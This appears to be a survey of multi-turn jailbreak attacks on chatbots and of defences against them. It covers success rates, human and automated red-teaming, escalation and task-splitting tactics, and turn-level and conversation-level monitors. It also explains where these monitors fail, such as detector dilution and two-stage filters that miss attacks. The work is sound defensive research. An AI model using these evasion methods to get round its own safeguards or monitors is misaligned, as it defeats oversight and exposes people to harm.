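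To test attacks on the safeguarded model, Anthropic uses an automated attacker that can send up to 400 messages, is told when a filter has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the session. The attacker must achieve a goal that a program can verify, such as encrypting a set of files in a test environment. By this measure, Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as its predecessor. The security company Gray Swan used its own trained attacker to seek information from Fable 5.1 in conversation. It got useful answers to 2 of 200 queries, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

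Comparing that 1 percent with Cisco's 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 does not measure progress, because the requests, the attackers and the definition of success all differed, and Gray Swan attacked a model with its safeguards on. Results can be hard to compare even within one company. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep pace with new kinds of attack, which makes the tests more relevant but weakens comparisons with earlier models.

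Attacks can succeed less often against a product than against the bare model it is built on, as the effect of Anthropic's system prompt shows. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang argues that the base model sets the floor on what any production system can achieve. This is true if it means that a weak model leaves more attacks for the other safeguards to stop.

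### Severity, effort and harm

A success rate gives a swear word and a set of weapon instructions the same weight if both are on the list of requests. Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak on four scales instead:

- how much it adds to what the attacker could already do
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how much human effort it takes to turn the output into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain the method

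An attack that succeeds on 90 percent of requests for insults could be minor on all four, while one that works on a single dangerous task could be serious on the first and third.

Most judges also rate how a reply reads rather than whether it would work. A language model judge can accept fluent instructions that contain a fatal error, and the attacker may not be able to spot the error either. Tests with a goal that a program can verify avoid this problem, but they suit computer attacks much better than threats, persuasion or chemistry.

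These rates mostly leave out the effort a real attacker has to make. An automated program can send 50 messages for each of 159 requests without tiring or losing its account, while a person needs time to do this and may attract the operator's attention. But a person can also spend days on the one output they want. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sending more than 6,500 messages about known software flaws, and did not get a complete working exploit from the model alone. These figures describe the work involved better than a percentage would, but they cover only one group of testers and one kind of harm.

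Trajectory Labs also obtained outputs that a success rate might miss. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that were each educational or defensive, which Anthropic's rules allow. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. A judge that examined Fable 5.1's replies one by one could have found no violation. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable's help. Testing this would require giving the same testers only the weaker model and comparing the results.

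Finally, the attack success rate does not count the harmless requests that a model refuses, so evaluations of a new model or defence also need to measure helpfulness.

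## Defences that judge one message at a time

Turn-level defences for early chatbots were usually toxicity classifiers trained on online comments. Such a classifier can do well on similar comments and still fail against someone who rewords an insult until it passes. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried to address this weakness by training classifiers on deliberate attacks and by changing what the chatbot does when the classifier flags a reply.

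### Classifiers hardened by human attack

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues trained a classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and paid crowdworkers to beat it. Workers scored a point for each message that the classifier labelled safe but they thought unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. Each worker could earn five points, with two tries at each. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on these and harmless messages, and had workers attack the new version. They did this for three rounds.

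Workers averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so retraining made the classifier harder to fool. It was still far from secure, since 18 percent of messages got past it in the third round. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 87 percent of the time.

The researchers scored their classifiers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall R (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags):

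F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A precision of 80 percent and a recall of 60 percent, for example, give an F1 of about 69. For comparison, Dinan and colleagues had workers write another 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. A classifier trained on these non-adversarial messages scored 42 on test messages from the three adversarial rounds, while one trained on the adversarial messages scored 68. About 18 percent of the non-adversarial messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1 to 3 percent of the adversarial messages, which relied more on negation and figurative language. Hardening also lowered F1 on the original Wikipedia comments from 83 to 78.

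In a further task, workers read part of a conversation between two people and continued it with an offensive message. The hardened classifier was given only the new message. The workers' average score rose again, to 2.89, and their messages became shorter, because they could write messages that were offensive only in context. Dinan and colleagues give the example of answering "Yes, you should definitely do it!" to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves.

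The paper's appendix reports that 77 percent of messages in this task passed the classifier, about as many as in the first round. With two tries per point, that would give a score near 4.7, so one of the two figures may be wrong, though both support the same conclusion. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the new messages, letting it read the conversation raised its F1 from 59 to 66. The same change lowered the F1 of a simpler classifier, which averages word vectors, from 37 to 24.

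### Adversarial conversations and a change of subject

Dinan and colleagues' workers attacked a classifier directly, without talking to a chatbot. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) paid people to talk to chatbots and provoke them into unsafe replies. Each conversation was meant to have 14 messages, or seven turns. The chatbot gave at least one offensive reply in 79 percent of the 5,784 conversations, even though several of the chatbots already had a safety filter.

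About a third of offensive messages got an offensive reply, as did 13 percent of inoffensive ones. A filter on users' messages would therefore stop many of these attacks but miss a substantial number. After the researchers advised workers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing, the workers got more unsafe replies while writing fewer unsafe messages themselves.

In Xu and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15 percent with each further message, making them about five times higher for the chatbot's last reply than for its first. Xu and colleagues think this happened because workers were learning the particular chatbot's weaknesses. The conversation history may also have contributed, since the chatbot's earlier replies were part of its input, and the analysis does not separate the two effects.

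In their main defence, the chatbot drafts a reply, and a classifier checks both the user's message and the draft. If it flags either, the system discards the draft and suggests a new subject, picked at random from 1,087 harmless topics. In one test, a user described stealing people's belongings in a park, and the system suggested talking about Cheetos. The suggestion enters the conversation history like any other reply.

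The researchers compared defences by having each version of the chatbot write the next reply in 180 adversarial conversations. Three people judged each reply. The chatbot in every row is BlenderBot, an open-domain model from Facebook.

| Defence | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Change of subject trained into the model, no filter | 75.6% |
| Two stages, with Dinan and colleagues' classifier | 78.2% |
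| Two stages, with a newer classifier | 87.2% |
| Two stages, with a classifier also trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

The classifier trained on adversarial conversations reads a few earlier messages as well as the latest one, so it is not strictly a turn-level defence. But the earlier messages helped only a little. On test messages from the adversarial conversations, the classifier had an F1 of 81, compared with 78 for a version that read only the latest message and 61 for a classifier of the same size that had never trained on such conversations. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on attacks against chatbots.

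With this classifier, the chatbot changed the subject in only 0.3 percent of its replies during normal conversation, and people found it about as engaging as the unprotected version. A cruder safeguard, which stopped the model from using any word on a list, hardly helped. The share of the model's replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged fell only from 10 percent to 8 or 9 percent, because the model still produced offensive replies from permitted words.

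The 94.4 percent comes from conversations that people had recorded with other versions of the chatbot. Nobody attacked the best system live, so nobody could look for its particular mistakes. The figure is also a rate per reply. If each of seven replies independently had a 5.6 percent chance of being unsafe, a third of conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. That estimate is too high for ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult conversations, but it may be too low for an attacker who learns from the replies.

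### Masking the words that led to a toxic reply

An abrupt change of subject avoids offence but interrupts the conversation. Mehrabi and colleagues, who built the fluent trigger attacks on DialoGPT, designed a defence that tries to answer the same message without the toxic content. It has five steps:

1. The chatbot drafts a reply, and a classifier called Toxic-bert checks it. If the draft passes, the user receives it.
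2. If Toxic-bert flags the draft, an explanation tool finds the word in the draft that contributed most to the toxic label.
3. A second tool finds the word in the user's message that contributed most to the chatbot's use of that toxic word.
4. The system masks the word in the user's message, and the chatbot writes a new reply.
5. Toxic-bert checks the new reply. If it is still toxic, the system goes back and masks more words.

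Suppose a user asks "Are my neighbours pigs or just lazy?" and the chatbot's draft reply is "They are pigs." The first tool picks out "pigs" in the draft, and the second traces it to "pigs" in the question. The chatbot then answers a version of the question with that word blanked out, and may say something harmless about laziness.

Masking one word was enough for nearly all the attacks. The exception was the universal trigger with a fluency term, for which about a tenth of cases needed two or three. Masking the attacker's trigger words, which a real defender would not know, removed between none and 77 percent of the toxic replies, depending on the attack. Tracing the cause worked better because other words in the attack message were sometimes more responsible for the reply than the trigger.

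People rated the new replies as more relevant to the conversation than a change of subject, but they rated only 27 conversations for each defence. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when no particular word makes a sentence toxic. It also searches only the attacker's latest message, so it would probably work less well when the cause is several turns back.

### When a classifier grades its own work

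The defence removed every toxic reply, as measured by Toxic-bert. This result was almost guaranteed because the procedure repeats until Toxic-bert classifies the reply as non-toxic. A classifier whose labels were unrelated to toxicity could also have produced a score of 100 percent.

Other tests gave lower figures. When the researchers typed their own attacks, a single round of the defence reduced toxic replies by 70 percent. Only about 10 percent of these attacks had worked without the defence, so the 70 percent is probably based on few replies.

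They also ran one round of the defence on GPT-2 with 100,000 prompts from a collection known to draw toxic text from language models. The number of toxic outputs fell by 81 percent as measured by Toxic-bert, 31 percent by Perspective API, and 23 percent by a safety classifier from Xu and colleagues.

Part of the gap probably comes from toxic replies that the defence never touched. The defence acts only on replies that Toxic-bert flags, and Mehrabi and colleagues found Toxic-bert the least sensitive of the three classifiers. If Toxic-bert flagged 300 of 1,000 toxic replies and the defence repaired all 300, the reduction measured by Toxic-bert would be 100 percent, but 700 toxic replies would remain. Some of the rewritten replies may also still be toxic, since the defence accepts any rewrite that Toxic-bert does not flag. The published totals do not separate these two causes. Perspective agreed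 most closely with human judgement, so 31 percent is probably the best of the three estimates.

Xu and colleagues had warned of this problem two years earlier. They pointed out that a two-stage system will appear perfect if its own classifier also grades the replies, and that a different classifier's grades will depend largely on how similar the two classifiers are. They recommended using only human judges for such systems, and so used them in their own comparison.

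### What a single message can reveal

A filter that reads only the reply gives the same words the same score in any conversation. This favours the defender if the reply is harmful on its own, and the attacker if it is harmful only in context.

Some target outputs, such as an explicit threat or a full set of weapon instructions, are recognisable on their own, so an output filter can catch them however many turns led to them. Suppose that escalation raises the chance that the model complies from 1 to 90 percent, and that the filter catches 95 percent of such replies. The attacker then succeeds in only 4.5 percent of attempts. When Crescendo was tested on Gemini, a separate filter caught replies that the model had generated. However, 20 independent attempts at 4.5 percent would succeed at least once about 60 percent of the time. An attacker may also get the same content in a form that the filter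 does not recognise.

Other replies are harmful only because of the message they answer. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, added replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3, and had people label which comments were offensive and which replies agreed with earlier comments. Reddit users expressed agreement in 42 percent of their replies to offensive comments and 13 percent of their replies to safe ones. The researchers suspect that people who disagree with an offensive comment tend not to answer it. The two models had learned the same tendency, and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

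Their comparison of four chatbots shows how a filter for offensive language would miss this. Each chatbot replied to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. BlenderBot gave the fewest offensive replies (13.6 percent, compared with 26 percent for DialoGPT) but agreed with the offensive comment most often (26 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for DialoGPT). At least 12 percent of BlenderBot's replies therefore agreed with an offensive comment but were not rated offensive themselves. Many of them opened with friendly phrases such as "I know right?"

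Selecting for inoffensive replies may even increase agreement with offensive comments. Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT further on replies that a classifier had labelled safe. By their automatic measures, offensive replies fell from 29.6 to 16 percent, while agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8 to 18.4 percent. The agreement figures are unreliable, though, because their classifiers for agreement reached an F1 of at most 46 on neighbouring messages, even with access to the comment as well as the reply. A classifier needs the context to recognise this kind of harm, but it can still misread that context.

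Training on replies that neither offended nor took a side worked better. In the human ratings, this version of DialoGPT agreed with 17.2 percent of the offensive comments, compared with 21.2 percent before, and replied offensively 18.4 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent before.

Harm can also be spread over several replies that are each harmless alone. An attacker might ask about the steps of a dangerous process separately and combine the answers. The testers who split a hacking task into educational and defensive requests used this approach. A better classifier cannot solve the problem if every reply in the attack also occurs in innocent conversations, because a filter that reads replies one at a time must either pass them in both settings or block them in both.

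A stricter turn-level filter raises more false alarms, and these accumulate over a conversation just as an attacker's chances of success do. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18 percent of harmless 20-message conversations.

### People against single-turn defences in 2024

By 2024 researchers had shifted their focus from toxic language to dangerous assistance, and many new defences changed the model itself instead of adding a filter. Developers still tested these defences mainly with automated single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four of them, all on versions of Llama 3 8B, against human attackers. (These are not the Li and colleagues who surveyed multi-turn attacks.) Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, alter the model's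 internal states to make harmful output less likely. LAT trains the model while an adversary disturbs those states, and DERTA teaches it to refuse even partway through a reply.

The attackers were experienced testers who could only send messages, read replies and choose among three settings for the randomness of the output. They attempted 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. One tester had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the result was only partly successful, a second tester started over. A third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then checked the successes that the reviewers had approved.

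The human testers reached success rates above 70 percent against defences that had held automated attacks to single-digit rates in earlier tests. Their success rate against CYGNET was 70.4 percent, while the automated attacks in its developers' paper had a rate of 0 percent. Against the other three defences, their success rates were 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined results of six automated attacks. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

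The team published 537 of the conversations, containing 2,912 user messages. The attack succeeded in all 537, so reusing them can test how well a defence recognises known attacks but cannot give a new success rate for human attackers. Some come from a separate experiment on a model trained to forget hazardous biology, where people again did better than the automated attacks.

This is strong evidence that defences which resist automated single messages can still fail against determined people. It is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation, because the type of attacker and the number of turns both changed. About 92 percent of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but Li, Han and colleagues did not test how the same people would do if limited to a single message.

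The testers also labelled each conversation with its main tactic. In 109 of the 537, about a fifth, this was escalation through a series of turns that each seemed harmless. In 156 it was disguising the request, for example with symbols or synonyms, and in 146 it was simply asking for the harmful content. In many of the conversations that didn't rely mainly on escalation, a good input filter could probably have caught one of the messages, or an output filter the final reply. The team used neither kind of filter, so the results apply only to the bare models.

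### Retests since 2024

Two later experiments tested newer models and detectors, but neither repeated the 2024 contest with human attackers. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran an automated attack on ten newer models, with 100 harmful requests for each. The attack develops up to six versions of a conversation in parallel, each up to five turns long, and abandons those that make little progress. It succeeded on 96 to 100 percent of requests with six of the models, and on 42 to 78 percent with the other four.

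The clearest difference was between two versions of Kimi K2. The attack succeeded on 97 percent of requests to the standard version and 42 percent of requests to the version that reasons before answering. Larger models were not generally more resistant than smaller ones.

The exact rates are uncertain because DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was one of the ten targets. In a sample of 500 conversations, a separate safety classifier's verdicts matched DeepSeek's in 79 percent of cases. DeepSeek labelled more replies harmful than the classifier did, so the success rates may be somewhat too high. Young did not test Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT, and developers' tests from late 2026 suggest that the strongest current models resist attacks better than most of these ten.

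In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested whether GradSafe, a detector designed for single messages, could tell the 537 human conversations from 2,000 real, mostly harmless conversations of similar length. GradSafe pairs a user's message with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. It then compares this change with the one typical of harmful requests. The researchers scored every user message and kept the highest score in each conversation.

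The reported measure is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B the result was 0.81. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 10 percent of the harmless conversations, the detector caught 51 percent of the attacks. Scoring all the user's messages together reduced the result to 0.74, probably because harmless text diluted the signal. On a Qwen model, scoring the messages together did better, but every version of the detector was close to guessing.

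The choice of harmless conversations made a large difference. When the researchers scored messages in groups of three, the result was 0.98 with harmless conversations written by a language model but 0.76 with real ones. A threshold that flagged 9 percent of the artificial conversations flagged 91 percent of the real ones, which would make the chatbot unusable. Success against known attacks is therefore weak evidence for a filter unless the test also includes realistic harmless conversations.

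Automated escalation was much harder to detect than the human attacks. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B and tested the detectors on 149 successful conversations. GradSafe's result fell to 0.50, so it could not distinguish the attacks from ordinary use. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, scored 0.14 when it read the user's messages one at a time, so it usually rated harmless conversations as more suspicious than the attacks. Both detectors received only the user's messages. The harmful content of a Crescendo attack usually appears in the chatbot's replies, so an output filter might have caught many of these attacks.

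## Defences that judge the whole conversation

Crescendo attacks looked no more suspicious than ordinary conversations to detectors that read only the user's messages. The obvious remedy is to let the safeguard also read the chatbot's replies and the earlier turns. This exposes attacks that a turn-level defence cannot catch, but makes the safeguard slower and gives it more harmless text to misread as harmful.

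### What a monitor can observe

Li and colleagues call the safeguard in a working product a monitor, to distinguish it from the judge in an experiment. A monitor has to infer the attacker's goal, which the judge is given. They describe three scopes of observation for a monitor: a single turn, a whole session, and a cross-session scope that covers several conversations, or several branches of the same one, together.

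How much a defender must monitor depends on how the attack is organised. Of the four categories in Li and colleagues' survey, dialogue escalation and strategy refinement are usually visible within one session. Trajectory branching is visible when the monitor can compare related branches, and session splitting is visible when it can link separate sessions and combine their answers. If an attack mixes these methods, the defender needs the widest scope that any of them requires.

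This describes where the evidence lies, but a defender can sometimes stop an attack with less of it. For example, an output filter can catch the final reply of an escalating conversation if that reply is recognisably harmful by itself. Li and colleagues' experiments covered only escalation and strategy refinement, so their claims about the other two categories rest on reasoning. That reasoning is strong for session splitting, because a monitor that reads only one session cannot identify an attack if every part of that session also occurs in innocent use.

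Branching can hide refusals from a monitor even within one conversation. The automated version of Crescendo deletes refused messages from the history, so a monitor that receives the same transcript as the model has no record of them. An operator could keep the deleted messages and give them to the monitor too, which would not require linking different sessions.

### Updating the risk after every turn

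A session-level monitor need not wait for the conversation to end. Li and colleagues suggest that it update its estimate as each turn arrives and act once the evidence crosses a threshold. Bayes' rule gives the ideal form of the update:

oddsₜ = oddsₜ₋₁ × P(turn t | attack, Hₜ₋₁) / P(turn t | harmless, Hₜ₋₁)

Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack, and the four turns of a particular conversation are 2, 4, 5 and 10 times as likely in an attack as in harmless use. The probability that this conversation is an attack rises to 0.2 percent after the first turn, then to 0.8, 3.8 and 29 percent after the next three.

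A monitor with a threshold of 3 percent blocks this conversation at the third turn, when there are about 25 harmless conversations with the same evidence for every attack. A threshold of 25 percent delays the block until the fourth turn, when there are only 2.5 harmless conversations per attack, but that is too late if the third reply completes the target output. Blocking at the third turn therefore makes sense only if stopping one attack is worth interrupting 25 harmless users. It may well be worth it if the target output is working weapon instructions, but surely not if it is a swear word.

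Nobody knows these likelihoods for real conversations, so practical monitors use rougher scores. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built one that needs no training. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5, giving a score R. Further prompts to a language model ask whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent and whether the chatbot's last reply may help someone do harm. The monitor combines the answers as

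F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · √(αJ_h² + βJ_r²)

where J_h and J_r stand for the verdicts on the history and the last reply. Each is zero if the verdict is favourable and a fixed positive number if it isn't. The chatbot answers normally if F is at most 2, answers under extra safety instructions if F is above 2 and at most 3.5, and refuses above that.

For example, suppose α and β are both one half and an unfavourable verdict counts as 2. A message rated 3 gets a cautious answer in a clean conversation, because F is 3. If both verdicts are unfavourable, F rises to 4 and the chatbot refuses the same message. The conversation's history has less effect on messages that are already alarming, and none on those rated 5.

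The monitor adds a penalty when the score F has not fallen over three consecutive turns. Taken literally, this rule also penalises a conversation whose score stays level, so a long, harmless discussion of a mildly sensitive subject could trigger it. After one refusal, the chatbot refuses everything else in the session.

Against X-Teaming, an attack that uses several language models to plan and revise its turns, the monitor reduced success on HarmBench requests from 100 to 4 percent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 87 to 1.6 percent on Llama 3 8B. Without the rule that makes refusals permanent, the success rate on Llama was 5.2 percent. Removing the check on the history raised it to 26 percent, and removing the rating of the current message raised it to 25 percent. Only 18 percent of attacks on Qwen and 29 percent on Llama triggered a refusal at the first turn, and most of the rest did so at the second.

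Ma and colleagues also shuffled the history before the monitor read it. Attack success against the two models rose from 0.7 to 1.3 percent and from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. They take this as evidence that the monitor uses the order of the turns, but such small differences could easily be chance. The monitor seems to get most of its useful evidence from the content of the earlier turns.

The effect on legitimate users is less clear. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, refusals rose by 2.8 percentage points on each model. These requests are single messages, so the test cannot measure the effect of permanent refusal. A false alarm becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer, and under this rule the first one ends the conversation.

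### Finding the turn that completes the harm

Ma and colleagues' monitor evaluates a reply only after the user has received it, and uses the result at the next turn. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that reads the draft reply together with the history and can withhold it. They define the turn at which it should do so as

t\* = the first t for which Hₜ₋₁, qₜ and the draft reply together contain enough information to achieve the harmful goal

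The same user messages can lead to different values of t\*, because a chatbot that gives only general answers may never supply enough information. A monitor that doesn't read the replies can't distinguish such a chatbot from one that answers in detail.

If the monitor blocks at exactly turn t\*, it prevents the harm without interrupting earlier turns. A later block is too late to prevent the harm. An earlier block stops the attacker but suggests that the monitor would also stop harmless users who ask similar questions, so training rewards it less. In one version of the scoring, a block at turn 3 when t\* is 5 receives three fifths of the full reward.

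Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 attack conversations and 8,000 harmless ones on chemistry and computer security. The harmless conversations use the same technical vocabulary as the attacks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to judge the conversation at each turn. The table gives percentages of harmless and attack conversations in the test set.

| Monitor | Harmless, never blocked | Attack, blocked at t\* | Attack, blocked early | Attack, blocked late or never |
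|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2, history and draft reply | 82.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, one training label per conversation | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

Llama Guard received the whole conversation and still let nearly every attack through, so access to the history is not enough. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it read the replies than when it read only the user's messages, though it also blocked fewer harmless conversations. The table is therefore good evidence that training on labelled turns helps, but weaker evidence that reading replies does, because the monitors that ignored replies were not trained on labelled turns.

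TurnGate still blocked one in six harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues chose these to resemble attacks, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The monitor also performed worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. It missed 21 percent of computer security attacks when it was trained on that subject, but 50 percent when it was trained only on chemistry.

In a live test, the attacker could change direction after each reply or block. With one round of five attempts, attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time. With five rounds the rate approached 68 percent, which was still lower than with the other monitors tested. Reading the draft reply in context makes an attack harder, but this monitor does not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

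### Reading an exchange at lower cost

Anthropic has used a similar idea in its products. Its 2025 constitutional classifiers used one filter to check the input and another to score the reply as the model wrote it. In the company's automated tests, they reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 percent. The output filter read the reply without the conversation, so an attacker could ask for dangerous content in a form that looked harmless on its own.

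The 2026 successor includes an exchange classifier, which reads each reply in the context of the conversation. To save computing, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. Suppose the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second uses 50, and the first passes on one exchange in a hundred. The average is then 1.5 units per exchange instead of 50. The design's weakness is that attacks the first classifier misses never reach the second.

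Anthropic reports that its filters need one-fortieth of the computation required to run its original exchange classifier on all traffic, and that their refusal rate on real traffic is 0.05 percent. This is the best evidence that reading replies in context is practical for a chatbot company. However, the filters cover a narrow range of very dangerous subjects, and a monitor for every kind of unwanted output would probably raise more false alarms.

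### When more history weakens the signal

A longer input can also make detection worse. When Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, on Llama 3.1 8B, it generally did worse the more messages it scored together. Even in conversations with at least seven user messages, an attack by a human tester had a 0.86 chance of outscoring a harmless conversation when GradSafe scored single messages, but a 0.74 chance when it scored the full history.

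Harmless text can dilute the signal from an unsafe message. As a rough illustration, suppose that each message contributes a vector of equal length, and that one points in the unsafe direction while nine others are perpendicular to it and to one another. The sum of all ten has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with the unsafe direction, compared with 1 for the unsafe message alone. Ordinary variation can easily hide the remaining signal.

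The researchers tried subtracting the effect of the context, removing directions typical of harmless conversations, and building a new reference from whole conversations. None of these improved on the original detector. On Qwen2.5 7B, the detector performed close to chance. With a threshold chosen on Llama, it flagged between 39 and 83 percent of harmless conversations on Qwen, depending on how much history it scored at once.

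So the signal found in single prompts is still present in some conversations with one model, but not reliably. Against Crescendo, with groups of three messages, it did worse than chance, at 0.31, because the attacks usually scored lower than harmless conversations. Sheta and colleagues withheld the chatbot's replies to test whether a detector could act before the model writes anything. Acting that early would be valuable for a system whose output can trigger actions, but the detector cannot use the evidence in the replies.

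Dilution need not defeat every session-level detector. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler describe a detector that encodes each turn as a compact representation instead of joining all the text into one input. A second part then relates the turns to one another and returns to the detail where needed. On 14,038 conversations, the detector reached an F1 of 94, about 7 points above Claude Opus 4.7, with half as many false alarms. This suggests that how a detector combines the turns matters as much as how many it reads. However, F1 on a test collection does not determine how many false alarms the detector would raise in traffic where attacks are rare.

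### Training the model on conversations

Developers can also train the chatbot itself to notice where a conversation is heading. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short assessment before each reply. The model first lists any signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as claims of authority or gradual escalation. It then makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is an attacker, scores both, and rates the conversation's risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

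The training data included 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. The model first learned to imitate a stronger model's assessments, and reinforcement learning then improved its own. Underestimating the risk by one point reduced the reward twice as much as overestimating it by one point. Unlike self-play, this method uses recorded attacks, which do not change as the model improves.

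Miah and colleagues compared seven defences on 120 requests kept out of training. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of seven multi-turn attacks, and the percentage of sensitive but harmless requests that the model answered in full.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Separate moderation model, adapted to conversations | 55.1 | 90.3 |
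| Neural barrier filter | Filter on the state of the conversation | 50.6 | 87.5 |
| X-Guard | Training on attack conversations with safe replies | 44.4 | 87.5 |
| Self-Reminder | Safety instructions added to the prompt | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| Red-Queen-Guard | Training to prefer safe replies in attack conversations | 37.5 | 78.8 |
| STAIR | Reasoning about safety before answering | 31.4 | 53.1 |
| TRACE | Reasoning about the whole conversation | 14.5 | 93.3 |

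Training on attack conversations helps, but the gain can be narrow. X-Teaming, an attack from the same team as X-Guard, still succeeded on 58 percent of requests against X-Guard. TRACE did better on attacks missing from its training. It cut the success rate of Foot-in-the-door from 81 to 20 percent and that of an analogy-based attack from 48 to 19 percent, though STAIR nearly matched it on the second. Crescendo succeeded less often against STAIR (10 percent) than against TRACE (14 percent), a difference of only five requests.

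TRACE's high rate of helpful answers is encouraging, since STAIR refused almost half of the harmless requests. However, both tests of helpfulness used single messages, so they do not measure how often the model would refuse harder cases, such as a nurse or novelist who has spent ten turns discussing poisons. TRACE's developers also ran the whole comparison themselves, including the competing defences.

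The same researchers estimated the effort needed for each success by dividing the average number of turns or attempts by the success rate. TRACE multiplied that effort by between 3 and 12 for six attacks and by 122 for the seventh. Repeated attempts still helped attackers. Given ten independent attempts, a strong single-message attack succeeded on 38 percent of requests after the training, down from 91 percent before it.

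### Barriers in a conversation and inside the model

The neural barrier filter in the table comes from *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, by Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu. It borrows the barrier function from control theory, where engineers use it to keep a machine within safe limits. The function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Under a common rule, its value can shrink by at most a fixed fraction, such as half, at each step, so it may go from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 but never reaches zero.

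Here the state is a list of numbers that summarises the conversation, and the system learns the boundary from examples. The filter can act when the conversation drifts towards that boundary, even if the latest message seems harmless. The method filters the conversation from outside the model and does not alter its internal computation, despite the word "steering".

The mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if the learned boundary is correct and the summary captures what matters. Miah and colleagues' results suggest that the boundary transfers poorly between attacks. With the filter on, ActorAttack, which approaches its target through related people and things, succeeded 7.5 percent of the time, but X-Teaming succeeded 86 percent of the time and Chain of Attack 87 percent.

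*BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a boundary between a model's safe and unsafe internal states and pushes the state back when it approaches the unsafe side. An operator can adjust the strength of the push without retraining. A stronger push reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on HarmBench requests to zero and often helped against an attack optimised for the defended model, but a weaker one better preserves performance on ordinary tasks. The method suits operators of open models, but a company cannot add it to a model it reaches only through an API.

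### A classifier that warns a medical chatbot

A monitor can warn the model instead of blocking the conversation. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a moderator on human-labelled conversations. The moderator looks for hidden intent and alerts the target model. This reduced attack success by 51.2 percent.

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, measured the benefits and false alarms of a similar defence for medical advice. They started with 466 risky questions that a patient might ask, such as whether bleach is safe on a wound, and had an attacking model press for an unsafe answer over three more turns. GPT-4.1 mini gave unsafe replies 35 percent of the time at the first turn and 79 percent at the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 32 percent to 4 percent. The model described the user's behaviour as manipulation in 1 percent of its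 first replies and 39 percent of its fourth. A history of pressure can therefore help a model resist, provided the model treats it as a warning.

In the defence, another copy of GPT-4.1 mini reads the conversation and classifies each message as harmless or as one of five kinds of medical risk. If it finds a risk, the system puts a warning about that risk before the user's message. This lowered the share of GPT-4.1 mini's replies that were unsafe at the fourth turn from 79 to 27 percent, though 46 percent were still unsafe at the second turn.

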